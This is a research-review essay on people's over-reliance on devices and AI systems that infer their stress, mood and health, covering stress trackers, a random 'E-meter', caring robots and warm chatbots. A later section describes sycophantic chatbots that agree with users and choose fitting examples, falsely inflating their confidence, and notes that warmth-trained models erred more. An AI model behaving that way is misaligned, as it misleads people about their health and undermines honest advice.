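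She could also reach 7 by underestimating her own accuracy. If she knew that the device's SD was 4 but thought her own was 8, she would again give the device a weight of 0.8. An observer who sees only her answer can't tell whether she trusts the device too much or her own perception too little.

If the device's SD really were 1, then 7 would be the right answer, and a woman who stuck to 3 would be relying on the device too little. Deferring to a device is reasonable when it measures something well and the person doesn't, as with pulse rate. It is harder to justify for felt stress, at least with the watch that Siepe and colleagues tested, whose scores were barely related to how stressed students felt.

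The rule assumes that both estimates concern the same quantity. If the watch correctly detects strong arousal after its wearer climbs the stairs, and the wearer correctly feels calm, an average of the two describes neither state. The rule also assumes that the two errors are independent, but they aren't when people see the reading before they consult their feelings. If a reading of 8 first pulls the woman's own sense from 3 to 5, and she then gives the reading its correct weight of 0.2, she ends up at 5.6 because she has counted the reading twice.

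To apply the rule, the wearer needs to know the device's error. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021) points out that a wearer can check a device by counting steps or heartbeats, but can't count stress. So she has to guess how accurate a stress score is from the device's reputation, its description or her own trials.

### One signal with two labels

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) began with a survey of 188 people about automatic tracking. Interest in tracking stress and emotion was strong, and many respondents expected a tracker to measure their emotions objectively. Hollis's dissertation reports their motives. Among people who wanted to track their use of time, 79.4% wanted to reach a goal or improve, while self-understanding was the leading motive for tracking stress (42.4%) and emotion (63.3%). One respondent wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions". People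 who have this difficulty have the most to gain from an accurate emotion tracker but are badly placed to notice when one is wrong.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 64 people, using a sensor that measures electrodermal activity. According to the dissertation, this line of work used abstract reasoning tasks and gave feedback through real-time vibrations. The researchers presented the signal as a sign of being "stressed", as a sign of being "alert and engaged", or without any interpretation.

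The way the signal was described changed how participants judged their own emotions. According to Dritsa and Houben's summary, the "stressed" description increased stress and the "engaged" one reduced it. Skin conductance rises with arousal from either stress or engagement, so the signal did not favour either label.

Participants reported strategies for testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had access to privileged information about their emotions. This belief is more specific than general trust in technology. A person who holds it can acknowledge feeling calm and still conclude that they are stressed, because they think the sensor detects something they can't feel. In terms of the weighting rule, they either assume the device's error is near zero or regard their own sense as a poor guide to what they "really" feel.

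The experiment doesn't show whether the label changed what participants felt or only what they reported. People in a laboratory often report what they think the researcher expects. Either way, self-report becomes a less reliable check on the label. The influence was statistically significant, but that doesn't show whether it was large enough to matter in daily life.

A later experiment in the dissertation suggests a limit to this effect. Participants solved 20 mathematics problems while holding a skin-conductance sensor, and a watch vibrated when the reading rose. This time everyone understood the vibrations as a sign of stress, and Hollis varied the stated purpose of the device. One group read that it would help them reduce stress, a second read the same and was also given a breathing technique, a third read that it would help them know themselves better, and a control group read no purpose.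 Well-being did not differ significantly between the groups, but the self-knowledge group felt more successful at achieving the device's stated goal and engaged more with the system.

### A meter that moved at random

The Hollis experiment used a real signal, but Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) removed it in *Dice in the Black Box* to see how much belief would remain. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge called the E-meter moved as they typed, and the researchers described it as an intelligent algorithm interpreting their feelings. In fact it moved up or down at random for each word of more than four letters, with a small bias that slowly carried it in one direction. Because it ignored short words such as "the", it seemed to pick out the meaningful ones.

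Its median accuracy rating was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate.

Springer and colleagues rightly call this a small pilot. Four of the 12 participants were the researchers' own contacts, who tried successive versions while the team fixed problems. No comparison group saw the same gauge with a more modest description, so the study can't separate the effect of the word "intelligent" from that of a moving needle. Chance also helped the gauge seem accurate, because a needle that drifts towards one end will often match the overall tone of someone's week. A person who saw this happen once had some reason to call the gauge accurate.

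The written comments are more informative than the rating because they show how people kept believing a device whose output was random. Springer and colleagues describe two ways this happened.

The first reason is that people test the machine in ways that only confirm what they already believe. One participant typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise each time and concluded that the algorithm associated family and trust with good feelings. A gauge moving at random would rise twice in a row about one time in four. When the gauge failed, participants made excuses for it. One wrote that they hadn't given it enough to work with. Another added a few positive words to a gloomy text, saw little response and found this "somewhat impressive", as if the algorithm had detected the trick. A fairer test would be to write ten clearly happy or sad sentences, predict the gauge's movement before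 each one and count the misses. People seldom test a gadget that way. Dritsa and Houben cite earlier research on fitness trackers in which users' own tests often led them to poor conclusions about accuracy.

The other reason people trust the algorithm is that they believe it can look past their words to their actual feelings. Three participants wrote as if it could. One of them had had a hard week but had written mostly about minor problems and a few pleasant events. This participant thought the text alone deserved a nearly neutral reading, but the gauge had gone much lower, which fitted the week better. Someone who thinks this way takes a reading that matches the text as evidence that the algorithm works and a mismatch as even stronger evidence, so no reading can count against it.

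The E-meter produced these beliefs with a needle and a sentence of explanation, without any warmth or show of care.

### Profiles that people hesitated to correct

People may believe a stress tracker partly because they had already seen the claim in the news that algorithms understand people better than people understand themselves. Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, examines this popular claim and traces it to technology entrepreneurs, corporations and journalists.

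In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, Warshaw and colleagues (2015) showed people profiles of their personality and values that a system called KnowMe had inferred from their social media posts. Good Times' *You Are What You Post* explains that such programs sort a user's words into categories and deduce traits from them, such as how extroverted or neurotic the person is. Participants found their profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm.

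According to Springer and colleagues, participants could edit the profile but hesitated to do so, even when they disagreed with it or thought it showed them in a bad light. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am".

KnowMe was a working system, unlike the E-meter, so some of this deference may have been justified. People can also be wrong about their own personalities. Hollis's dissertation describes a study that compared people's ratings of their own traits with test results and peers' judgements. Participants rated themselves less accurately on intelligence, where they have more reason to flatter themselves, than on extraversion. A KnowMe user who left an unflattering trait in place may have been modest and correct. The KnowMe research was an early qualitative study of people's reactions, and it doesn't provide a rate of over-reliance.

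The paper's finding about the edit button is its most useful for care settings, because designers often treat the chance to correct a record as a safeguard. If people feel unqualified to correct a description of their own character, residents of a monitored home may also leave a wrong note about their mood or sleep uncorrected, and a relative who reads it later could take their silence for agreement.

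### What the label "AI" adds

KnowMe and the E-meter both came with a description of a clever algorithm. Placebo experiments isolate the effect of such a description by giving it to people along with a system that does nothing. The term "placebo" comes from medicine, where patients can feel better after a sugar pill because they expect to.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles online. They told one group that an AI was reading their heart rate and facial expression through the webcam to infer their stress and adjust the difficulty accordingly. They told another group that the difficulty depended on their mistakes, while a control group expected no adjustment. The difficulty was not actually adjusted for any of the groups.

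Afterwards, 255 participants rated how well the puzzles had adapted to their stress, on a scale from 5 to 35. The control group averaged 15.1, the group told about mistakes 16.6, and the group told about stress detection 19.1. People therefore perceived the kind of adaptation they had read about. But the midpoint of the scale is 20, so the description of stress detection made people less sceptical but still left them, on average, undecided.

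In a second experiment, 75 people worked both with and without the supposed stress-reading AI. They expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles (61%) with it and 21.1 (53%) without it, but they solved almost the same share in both conditions (61.2% and 60.8%). Afterward, they still rated their performance higher with the AI.

More recent work finds the same rise in expectations but less effect on interaction outcomes. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse that was described in three ways. In one condition, it was described as a plain mouse. In another, predictive AI supposedly smoothed the cursor's path. In the third, students rested their free hand on a fake sensor that supposedly read their heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat so that an AI could tune the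 mouse to their body.

| Description of the mouse | Expected performance (1 to 7) | Perceived workload (0 to 100) | Clicks that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6 | 39.2 | 9.0% |
| Predictive AI | 5.6 | 37.6 | 8.2% |
| AI with body sensor | 5.6 | 35.7 | 9.0% |

Expectations rose by about two points in both AI conditions, and adding a body sensor to the story raised them no further than the software claim alone. The other differences in the table could easily be due to chance, but the study was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small effect on workload or accuracy. Nearly all the students came from technical subjects, yet none suspected deception, even when asked about it at the end.

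The interviews gave less clear results than the questionnaires. Most students said they had noticed some AI support and described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster. Von Felten and colleagues also cite an experiment in which labelling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how much they followed its advice. The label's effect on attitudes is therefore better established than its effect on reliance.

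These two experiments concern performance, and a mouse user can see when the cursor misses the target. Someone who trusts a stress tracker's mood reading too much has no similar check. Only their own sense of their mood could contradict the reading, and the reading may already have changed that sense. The placebo effect could therefore be stronger for mood readings than for a clicking task, but the experiments did not test this.

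### Predictions about oneself

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) asked 238 people to play an investment game and then showed them invented predictions about their future investing. The researchers told them that the predictions came from an AI, astrology and a personality test.

Lee and colleagues estimate that women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group in their statistical model, rated the validity of the AI's favourable predictions at about 5.1 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality test scored about the same as the AI. People who believed one source tended to believe the others. Those with stronger paranormal beliefs also tended to rate the AI's predictions higher, but a more analytical thinking style made no reliable difference. The researchers conclude that belief in AI predictions rests more on mental shortcuts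 than on critical evaluation.

Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, which puts the same reference group at about 3.9, just under the midpoint of the scale. So people were convinced mainly by flattering invented predictions about themselves. The drop was similar for all three sources, which suggests a general reluctance to accept bad news. That reluctance could protect people from a false alarm about their health, but it could also lead them to dismiss a true one. It would not protect them from false reassurance, such as a good recovery score on the first day of an infection.

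The study measured ratings, not actions. The predictions were about future behaviour with money, so participants couldn't check them against anything they felt at the time.

### What happens with present systems

The skin-conductance experiment, the E-meter and KnowMe are all at least eight years old, and none appears to have been repeated with a current AI model in a published study. In the closest recent studies, an AI described people's own feelings to them, and people resisted its descriptions more.

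In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), one group of participants saw an automatic analysis of the emotions in messages they had written. The E-meter imitated roughly this situation with a random algorithm. Just over half of the group (58.3%) appreciated the system and the idea behind it, but others doubted its accuracy. Four participants reported that the emotions on the dashboard differed from what they had felt. The algorithm handled context poorly, which led people to disregard the feedback.

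*Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied AI rewrites of people's own accounts of their troubles. The rewrites stayed in the first person and used cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that restates a distressing thought in a more helpful way. Participants objected when the positive wording contradicted what they felt. One wanted "to have control over how my feelings are described". Some also felt intruded upon because the AI spoke in their voice without knowing enough about their lives. Many regarded the text as outside advice, and one compared the AI to a stranger whose praise meant little.

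These results conflict with the older ones less than they appear to. People who have just written about a painful experience know how it felt, so their own error is small and the weighting rule gives the machine little influence, whereas participants in the skin-conductance experiment were judging a vague state of arousal in the middle of a task, with a sensor attached to them. The recent systems also worked from text that the users had written, so users could see what the algorithm had missed. People can't check a sensor reading this way, which makes it easier to keep believing that the machine has privileged access to their state.

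The methods may also explain part of the difference. Interviews tend to pick up resistance and miss quiet acceptance, because someone whose feelings have shifted to fit the reading has no mismatch to report.

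## What the caring role adds

People believed the random E-meter even though nothing about it suggested care. A robot that acts as a nurse, or a chatbot that asks how someone slept, might persuade them more. Measuring the difference would take two systems that give people the same wrong inferences and differ only in their role:

added over-reliance = share of wrong inferences accepted from the caring system − share accepted from the neutral one

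The closest experiments all differ from this design. Some change a system's face or manner along with its role, and others measure how much people like or trust a system rather than what they accept from it.

### Five ways it could work

Suppose a home robot tells a widower that he slept badly and should skip his morning walk, although he woke feeling rested. He may give in because he thinks it understands sleep as well as a nurse does, or because he is sure it wants the best for him. He may also give in because he has grown fond of it after months of company, because he needs it for his pills and has nobody else to ask, or because he finds it rude to argue with something that has just asked kindly after his health.

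| Reason for accepting | What the person thinks or feels | What an experiment could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed expertise | It knows about health | A medical or a non-medical job |
| Presumed goodwill | It wants what is best for me | A warm or a neutral manner |
| Gratitude and attachment | It has been good to me | Weeks of help beforehand, or none |
| Dependence | I can't manage without it | Whether other help is available |
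| Social cost | It would be rude to argue | Answering it directly or in private |

Presumed expertise and goodwill are beliefs about the adviser that can be correct. Real expertise means a smaller error, so the weighting rule gives a more expert device more weight. Goodwill is a weaker reason to give it weight, because a robot with a loose sensor makes wrong inferences even if its makers meant well. Gratitude, need and politeness have no bearing on accuracy, so a person moved by them would accept wrong inferences as readily as right ones.

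People may also agree with a robot out of politeness without acting on what it says. If the widower agrees with the robot and then goes for his walk anyway, he hasn't relied on it, and a study that records only his agreement would wrongly count it as reliance.

### A robot that contradicts someone's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a conversation with a family healthcare robot. The robot's job was to keep the household's health records, book doctor's appointments and manage everyone's medicines. The user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then says that it is 4 PM and time for the user's medicine. The user remembers the medicine being due at 5 PM. Participants imagined themselves in the user's place and chose whether and when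 to take the medicine.

Of the 176 people, 113 chose 4 PM (the robot's time), 53 chose 5 PM, one would not take the medicine and nine gave some other answer. Among the 166 who chose between the two times, 68% followed the robot.

The researchers varied the robot's manner and how much it explained. The sociable version greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured as it spoke. The unsociable version gave only the necessary information. When the user questioned the time, some robots explained in detail and provided system records, while others did not explain.

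| Manner | Explanation | Followed the robot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | None | 34 of 43 | 79% |
| Sociable | Detailed | 28 of 41 | 68% |
| Unsociable | None | 27 of 40 | 68% |
| Unsociable | Detailed | 24 of 42 | 57% |

Across all rows, 62 of 84 people (74%) followed the sociable robot and 51 of 82 (62%) followed the unsociable one. Of the 83 people whose robot explained nothing, 61 (73%) followed it, as did 52 of the 83 (63%) whose robot explained itself. Neither difference was statistically significant.

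That is weak evidence that manner makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a sociable manner, calculated from these counts, runs from about 2 percentage points lower to 26 points higher, so a moderate effect is still possible. A study would need about 250 people in each group, three times as many as this one had, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points.

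The explanation had a much clearer effect on whom people blamed. Participants gave the most likely reason for the mismatch in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers.

| Most likely reason | No explanation (88 people) | Detailed explanation (88 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Someone else changed the robot's information | 5% | 35% |
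| The robot malfunctioned or had wrong information or settings | 20% | 19% |

The robot's explanation mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, which strongly suggested that a partner or child had edited the schedule. Without the explanation, half of the participants attributed the mismatch to the user. The explanation made little difference to suspicion of the robot itself.

Many people followed the robot despite their suspicions. Of the 63 who blamed the user, 55 (87%) took the medicine at 4 PM. So did 16 of the 35 who suspected a problem with the robot, and 12 of the 35 who thought someone had changed its information. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overtrust and suggest that going along with a machine takes less effort. But participants chose a time before they gave a reason, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice. They may also have thought that taking a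 pill an hour early would do little harm.

The story leaves the correct time unclear, so we cannot tell how many of the 113 accepted a wrong inference, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The memory also belonged to a fictional person in a video, and participants were only told about it, whereas someone at home might clearly remember the doctor saying "five o'clock".

The more serious limit for the question of care is that all four robots were family healthcare robots, so the study cannot show whether the caring role made them more persuasive. A phone calendar that showed 4 PM might also have persuaded 68% of people. The study does show that people can defer in this way without being attached to a robot or dependent on it, because participants had never met the robot and would never need it. They also did not have to contradict it in person, since they answered in a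 questionnaire.

### Presumed expertise

A picture of a doctor can make people depend more on the same advice. In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) asked 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83, none diabetic, to imagine they had recently been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and answer 30 questions about managing it. A third of the participants worked alone. The others had a simulated smartphone app that suggested answers and showed a picture of either a set of gears or a smiling young woman doctor. The app was wrong on ten questions, starting with question eight, and participants learned the correct answer after each question.

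Participants could accept the app's suggestion, reject it, or look at the other options before deciding, which added a 30-second delay. The researchers used these choices to score dependence from 1 (rejecting at once) to 4 (accepting at once).

| | Students, gears | Students, doctor | Older people, gears | Older people, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence (1 to 4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
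| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Correct answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |

The doctor increased dependence in both age groups, but only the students reported more trust in it. A questionnaire alone would have missed the older participants' greater dependence.

A person who accepted every suggestion from the app would have been correct 67% of the time, and the groups with the doctor scored 65% and 66%. People who accepted nearly every suggestion would get similar scores, but other mixtures of right and wrong choices could also produce them. The dependence score combines right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't give an over-reliance rate. People still scored higher with either version of the app than they did working alone, when students scored 49% and older people 54%.

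Pak and colleagues present the result as an effect of human likeness. But the doctor's picture, unlike the gears, conveyed both a human face and a medical qualification, so either could have contributed. A study could separate the two by presenting the same woman as a doctor to one group and as a shop assistant to another. A human-sounding voice with a medical title raises the same problem. Human likeness alone has usually had modest effects. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies cited by Pak and colleagues, giving an interface a human-like face correlated at only 0.16 with people's opinions of it and 0.09 with their performance.

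People may also infer medical competence from skill at something else. In *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions* (Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025), 23 people aged 60 to 80 played a cognitive game with two similar-looking robots at the University of Plymouth. One robot answered accurately and corrected the other's repeated mistakes. Participants trusted the accurate robot more and were more willing to use it, though many favoured the other for its looks or its human-like fallibility, which some took for intelligence. The session also made them more willing to use robots in sensitive, health-related settings, although a robot's success at a game is poor evidence that it can manage someone's health.

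An earlier experiment in the same Plymouth project explicitly presented a robot as an expert. Thirty people aged 60 to 80 met an actor playing a pharmacist's assistant. The actor gave each of them two boxes representing food supplements, told them that a small humanoid robot was a professional health adviser, and left them to question it. For half of the participants, the robot only answered questions about the two boxes. For the other half, it then also recommended a third supplement, which the assistant had not given them, based on symptoms they had reported beforehand.

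The experiment detected no loss of trust in the robot when it went beyond the human's advice. Both groups rated their trust in robots' advice on supplements about the same before and after the conversation. On average, the 15 people who received the extra recommendation answered above the midpoint of the scale when asked whether they trusted it and whether they would have taken the supplement had it been real. They also reported little discomfort.

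Trust did not extend to riskier advice. Among people who had only had their questions answered, trust in robots' advice on prescription medicines fell from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7. It fell by about half a point in the other group, which could be due to chance. The researchers speculate that a robot that volunteers recommendations seems more competent and so keeps people's trust. There is little evidence for this, because the difference between the two falls was well within what chance would produce.

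The robot drew its answers from public guidance by Britain's National Health Service, and no participant ingested anything. Every participant heard the robot described as a professional adviser. The experiment therefore shows that some older people are open to sound advice from a robot presented as an expert, but not how much that description influenced them or what they would have done with bad advice.

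### Goodwill and a warm manner

Greetings and empathy are supposed to convey that a system means well. But in Wang and colleagues' medicine experiment, scores on the benevolence scale of the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the four robots. So even if the sociable robot did persuade more people, perceived goodwill may not have been the reason.

A chatbot experiment isolated the effect of manner more cleanly, because its warm and neutral versions gave the same initial answers in different wording. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per head. The chatbot suggested an answer to each and was wrong on three of them. The warm version's answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words throughout, and ended with a cheerful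 offer of further help. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than with the neutral one (p = 0.030). The estimated odds of agreement were about twice as high. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. This estimate is imprecise, and anything from 52% to 80% would fit the data.

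Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect of warmth was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (0.66 on the model's scale, against 0.72) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The simpler reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. If so, warmth would raise over-reliance and lower under-reliance, and whether it helped or hurt users would depend on how often the chatbot was right.

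The warm manner did not significantly change how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This doesn't rule out an effect on reliance, because each question had four options, and a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the two other wrong ones.

Warmth made no detectable difference to checking either. People's habits mattered far more. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look beyond the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues suspect that warmth matters after the search, when a person who has found conflicting sources sides with the friendly one. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them saw its cheerfulness as a reason to trust it less.

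The two versions also differed less in warmth than their labels suggest. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.7 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.8, already above the middle of the scale. A plainer system might have shown a larger gap in agreement. On the other hand, people answering a question about forests have no feeling or memory of their own to check the answer against, and a cheerful quiz assistant has no caring role. The result makes it plausible that a health chatbot's warmth increases over-reliance, but confirming this would require a test with health inferences.

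Warmth can change the advice as well as how users receive it. In separate work, Ibrahim and other colleagues found that language models trained to be warm made more errors. A health assistant trained this way could therefore make more wrong inferences, and its users could accept a larger share of them. As an invented example, suppose a neutral chatbot makes 10 wrong inferences in 100 and its user accepts half of them, or five. If a warmer version makes 15 and its user accepts two thirds, the user ends up with ten. A comparison that gives both versions the same opening answers, as the quiz did, leaves out the additional errors and so could understate the harm.

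### Receiving care, needing it and arguing with it

Being looked after may matter more than any title or tone. In *Caregiving role in human-robot interaction*, Kim, Park and Sundar (2013) had 60 college students interact with a robot in an ophthalmologist's consultation. The robot treated some of the students as patients, while the others played the doctor and treated the robot. Students who received care saw the robot more positively than students who gave it.

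The researchers then asked what linked the role to these opinions. Their statistical analysis suggested that the role affected trust and satisfaction with the relationship by changing how much students felt they gained from the relationship. It also suggested that the role affected how human and how intelligent the robot seemed by changing the robot's social presence. Penn State's account of the experiment explains that a robot with strong social presence comes across as an authentic person.

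Feeling that one gains from a relationship is close to gratitude, but a single role-play session can hardly create attachment. The two roles also differed in expertise, since one robot was a doctor and the other a patient, and the comparison included no robot outside care. The study measured trust rather than reliance, and in the diabetes experiment stated trust and dependence on the app correlated at only 0.35.

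Pak and colleagues describe an experiment by Bickmore and others in which older adults had an on-screen agent that talked with them and encouraged them to walk. Over two months, their step counts rose, while those of people who received only pamphlets did not. Pak and colleagues point out that the agent may have worked through friendship or merely by reminding people more often. Its advice was also good, so people were right to follow it.

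In a pilot study that preceded the Plymouth supplement experiment, a robot's sociable behaviour did not restore older people's trust after it had made a mistake. They cared more about whether it did the job reliably. This counts against the idea that people will forgive any mistake by a caring system. However, the finding may only apply to mistakes people can see, and a false inference about sleep or stress is usually harder to see.

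Dependence may keep people relying on a system that they neither like nor especially trust. A man whose robot dispenses his pills may follow its schedule because he has stopped keeping one himself. His daughter, who lives two hours away, may act on the monitor's alerts because she has no other source. Wang and colleagues predict that overtrust will grow as people get used to a home robot's support, but they did not observe this, since their participants watched a single video. A user who relies on the system daily could equally learn where it fails, since they have more chances to notice its errors.

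The usual laboratory set-ups remove most of the awkwardness of contradicting a helper. In the diabetes experiment people clicked "disagree" beside a still photograph, and in the quiz they picked an answer on a form. Politeness therefore can't account for much of the acceptance in these experiments, but it could add to acceptance in a real home, where a resident would have to tell a robot directly that it is wrong, perhaps with a nurse listening.

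### Separating the role from everything else

The effect of a role is hard to isolate because people expect whoever holds it to look and behave in certain ways. Tay, Jung and Park (2014), in *When stereotypes meet robots*, gave a robot either a healthcare or a security job and used non-verbal cues to make it seem male or female, extroverted or introverted. The 164 participants preferred robots whose gender and personality matched the stereotype for the job, and personality mattered more than gender. Tay's thesis, *Understanding the effect of role gender and personality stereotypes on user acceptance*, describes an earlier survey of 198 people that identified those stereotypes.

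The fit between a robot's manner and its job complicates any claim about caring roles in general. If a nurse robot is more persuasive than a guard robot, the reason may be that its gentle manner suits a nurse and would seem odd in a guard. Giving both robots the same manner to keep the comparison fair would make one of them fit its job less well. The experiment also measured acceptance of the robot itself, and a person can accept a healthcare robot but still ignore what it infers about their mood.

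Relatives and carers who act on someone's behalf raise a further problem because they can perceive even less of that person's state directly. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard surveyed parents for *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (2018) because they were concerned that children, parents and other carers might overtrust robots used in children's treatment. Their results suggested that overtrust of exoskeletons, wearable robots that support a child's movement, may be a problem, although parents also worried about safety. In *Trust and Pediatric Exoskeletons*, a later comparison of parents with clinicians, Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues caution that surveys may only partly show how people will behave. A parent who trusts an exoskeleton is also trusting it to hold a child up, which differs from believing a monitor's inference about the child's pain.

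It is reasonable to suspect that people over-rely on an AI because of its caring role, but these experiments don't prove it. The strongest support for part of this hypothesis comes from the diabetes app, where a doctor's picture changed what people did with fallible health advice. However, the effect may have come from the friendly face rather than the doctor's role. The quiz shows that warm wording can increase acceptance of wrong answers, but it didn't involve care or health. There is even less evidence for the effects of gratitude, dependence and social cost, and it doesn't separate them from the effects of reminders, expertise or habit.

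A direct test would not be hard to set up. A home robot with the same face and voice could give two groups identically worded reminders about vitamin tablets, some of them deliberately wrong. One group would be told that it was a nursing robot, and the other that it was a household manager that also looked after the heating and the bins. Participants would note what they remembered before each reminder, so that researchers could count how often a false one changed their minds. A third group with reminders from an ordinary phone calendar would show how much people defer to any written schedule. To detect a difference of about 12 points, the gap between the sociable and unsociable robots in the medicine experiment, each group would need roughly 250 people. Testing attachment and dependence would take longer, because some participants would have to live with the robot for weeks before its first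 false reminder.

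## How acceptance changes with agreement, experience and doubt

How readily people accept a system's inferences varies with the situation. The same person may drop their own diagnosis when a chatbot contradicts it, become more confident in a wrong guess because the chatbot agrees, stop checking a home monitor after three uneventful weeks, and give up on a stress score after a few odd readings.

### Contradiction and agreement

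In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) measured the immediate effect of being contradicted. Each of 81 people read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice presented as an AI symptom checker then recommended a diagnosis and gave a brief reason, and the person chose again. The recommendation matched the person's first choice in four cases and differed from it in the other four.

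| | AI agreed (324 trials) | AI contradicted (324 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

When the AI contradicted people's diagnoses, their confidence fell slightly on average, but the change depended on whether they switched. In the 176 trials where they kept their own diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the other 148, they switched to the AI's diagnosis and were 0.24 points more confident in it than they had been in their own.

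The experiment measures influence rather than over-reliance because the researchers scored no option as correct, so some of the 148 switches may have been improvements. The researchers are not doctors, and they built the cases from an artificially generated dataset.

Half of the recommendations came in a human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat synthetic one. Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy but no more competent, and it had no detectable effect on what they did. The estimates for confidence and decision time are precise enough to make a large effect unlikely, but the estimate for changes of diagnosis is too imprecise to support that conclusion. Both voices read the same text, whereas the wording varied in the quiz with the warm chatbot, where there was an effect.

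Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the lopsided confidence ratings to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gain after agreement. But an unbiased person can also change their answer. Suppose someone thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely and B and C 20% each, and believes that the AI picks the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15%. If the AI recommends A, the probability of A rises to 87.5%. If it recommends B, A falls to 35% and B rises to 54%. The person should then switch to B, with about 6 points less confidence than they had in A, whereas agreement would have raised their confidence by 27.5 points. Bias may still have contributed to the result, but some asymmetry would appear without it.

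Many people with an odd symptom don't know what it is, but they can't say so if a study makes them choose a diagnosis. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with access to AI advice almost never said "I don't know", whether they had asked for the advice or it had appeared unasked. The questions were designed so that the advice was wrong, and these people were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them more willing to say they didn't know, but still far less willing than people without AI. A sleep score could have a similar effect on someone who woke up unsure how well they had slept.

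### False confirmation

A false confirmation occurs when an AI agrees with a person's wrong diagnosis. The term comes from earlier research on pathologists, which shared a researcher with the voice experiment. When an AI's estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, the agreement reinforced the mistake.

How much agreement should reassure someone depends on how it came about:

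odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the belief is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong)

Suppose a man thinks his tiredness is equally likely to come from overwork or anaemia, and he suggests overwork to a chatbot. A chatbot that judges independently and is right 80% of the time agrees with probability 0.8 if he is right and 0.2 if he is wrong. Its agreement multiplies his odds by four, which raises his confidence in overwork from 50% to 80%. A chatbot that agrees with whatever he suggests would agree in both cases, so his confidence should stay at 50%. If he mistakes it for an independent judge, his confidence will still rise to 80%. Three such answers, each taken as fresh evidence, would raise it to 98%.

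*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its user, picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples that represent the world. Each example makes the user more confident but brings them no closer to the truth. Even a perfectly rational person makes this error, without any wishful thinking, if they assume the examples are representative.

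A sensor's reading doesn't depend on its wearer's opinion, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement from a sycophantic chatbot. It can still be coincidence, though. If someone feels rested on 70% of mornings and an unrelated score is good on 70% of mornings, the two will match 58% of the time. Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026), in *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, interviewed 17 regular exercisers who wore a Whoop band or an Oura ring, devices that give a daily score for recovery or readiness. Many valued the score because it confirmed how they felt. One was sure they could tell when to rest without it, but expected to feel lost if it were gone.

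### Weeks without a visible problem

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach asked 110 people in a single session to imagine a 28-day safari holiday during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants could go on safari or take a dull car trip to a village to check by phone that the cat had eaten. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. Anyone who skipped the check on those days lost the cat.

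| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
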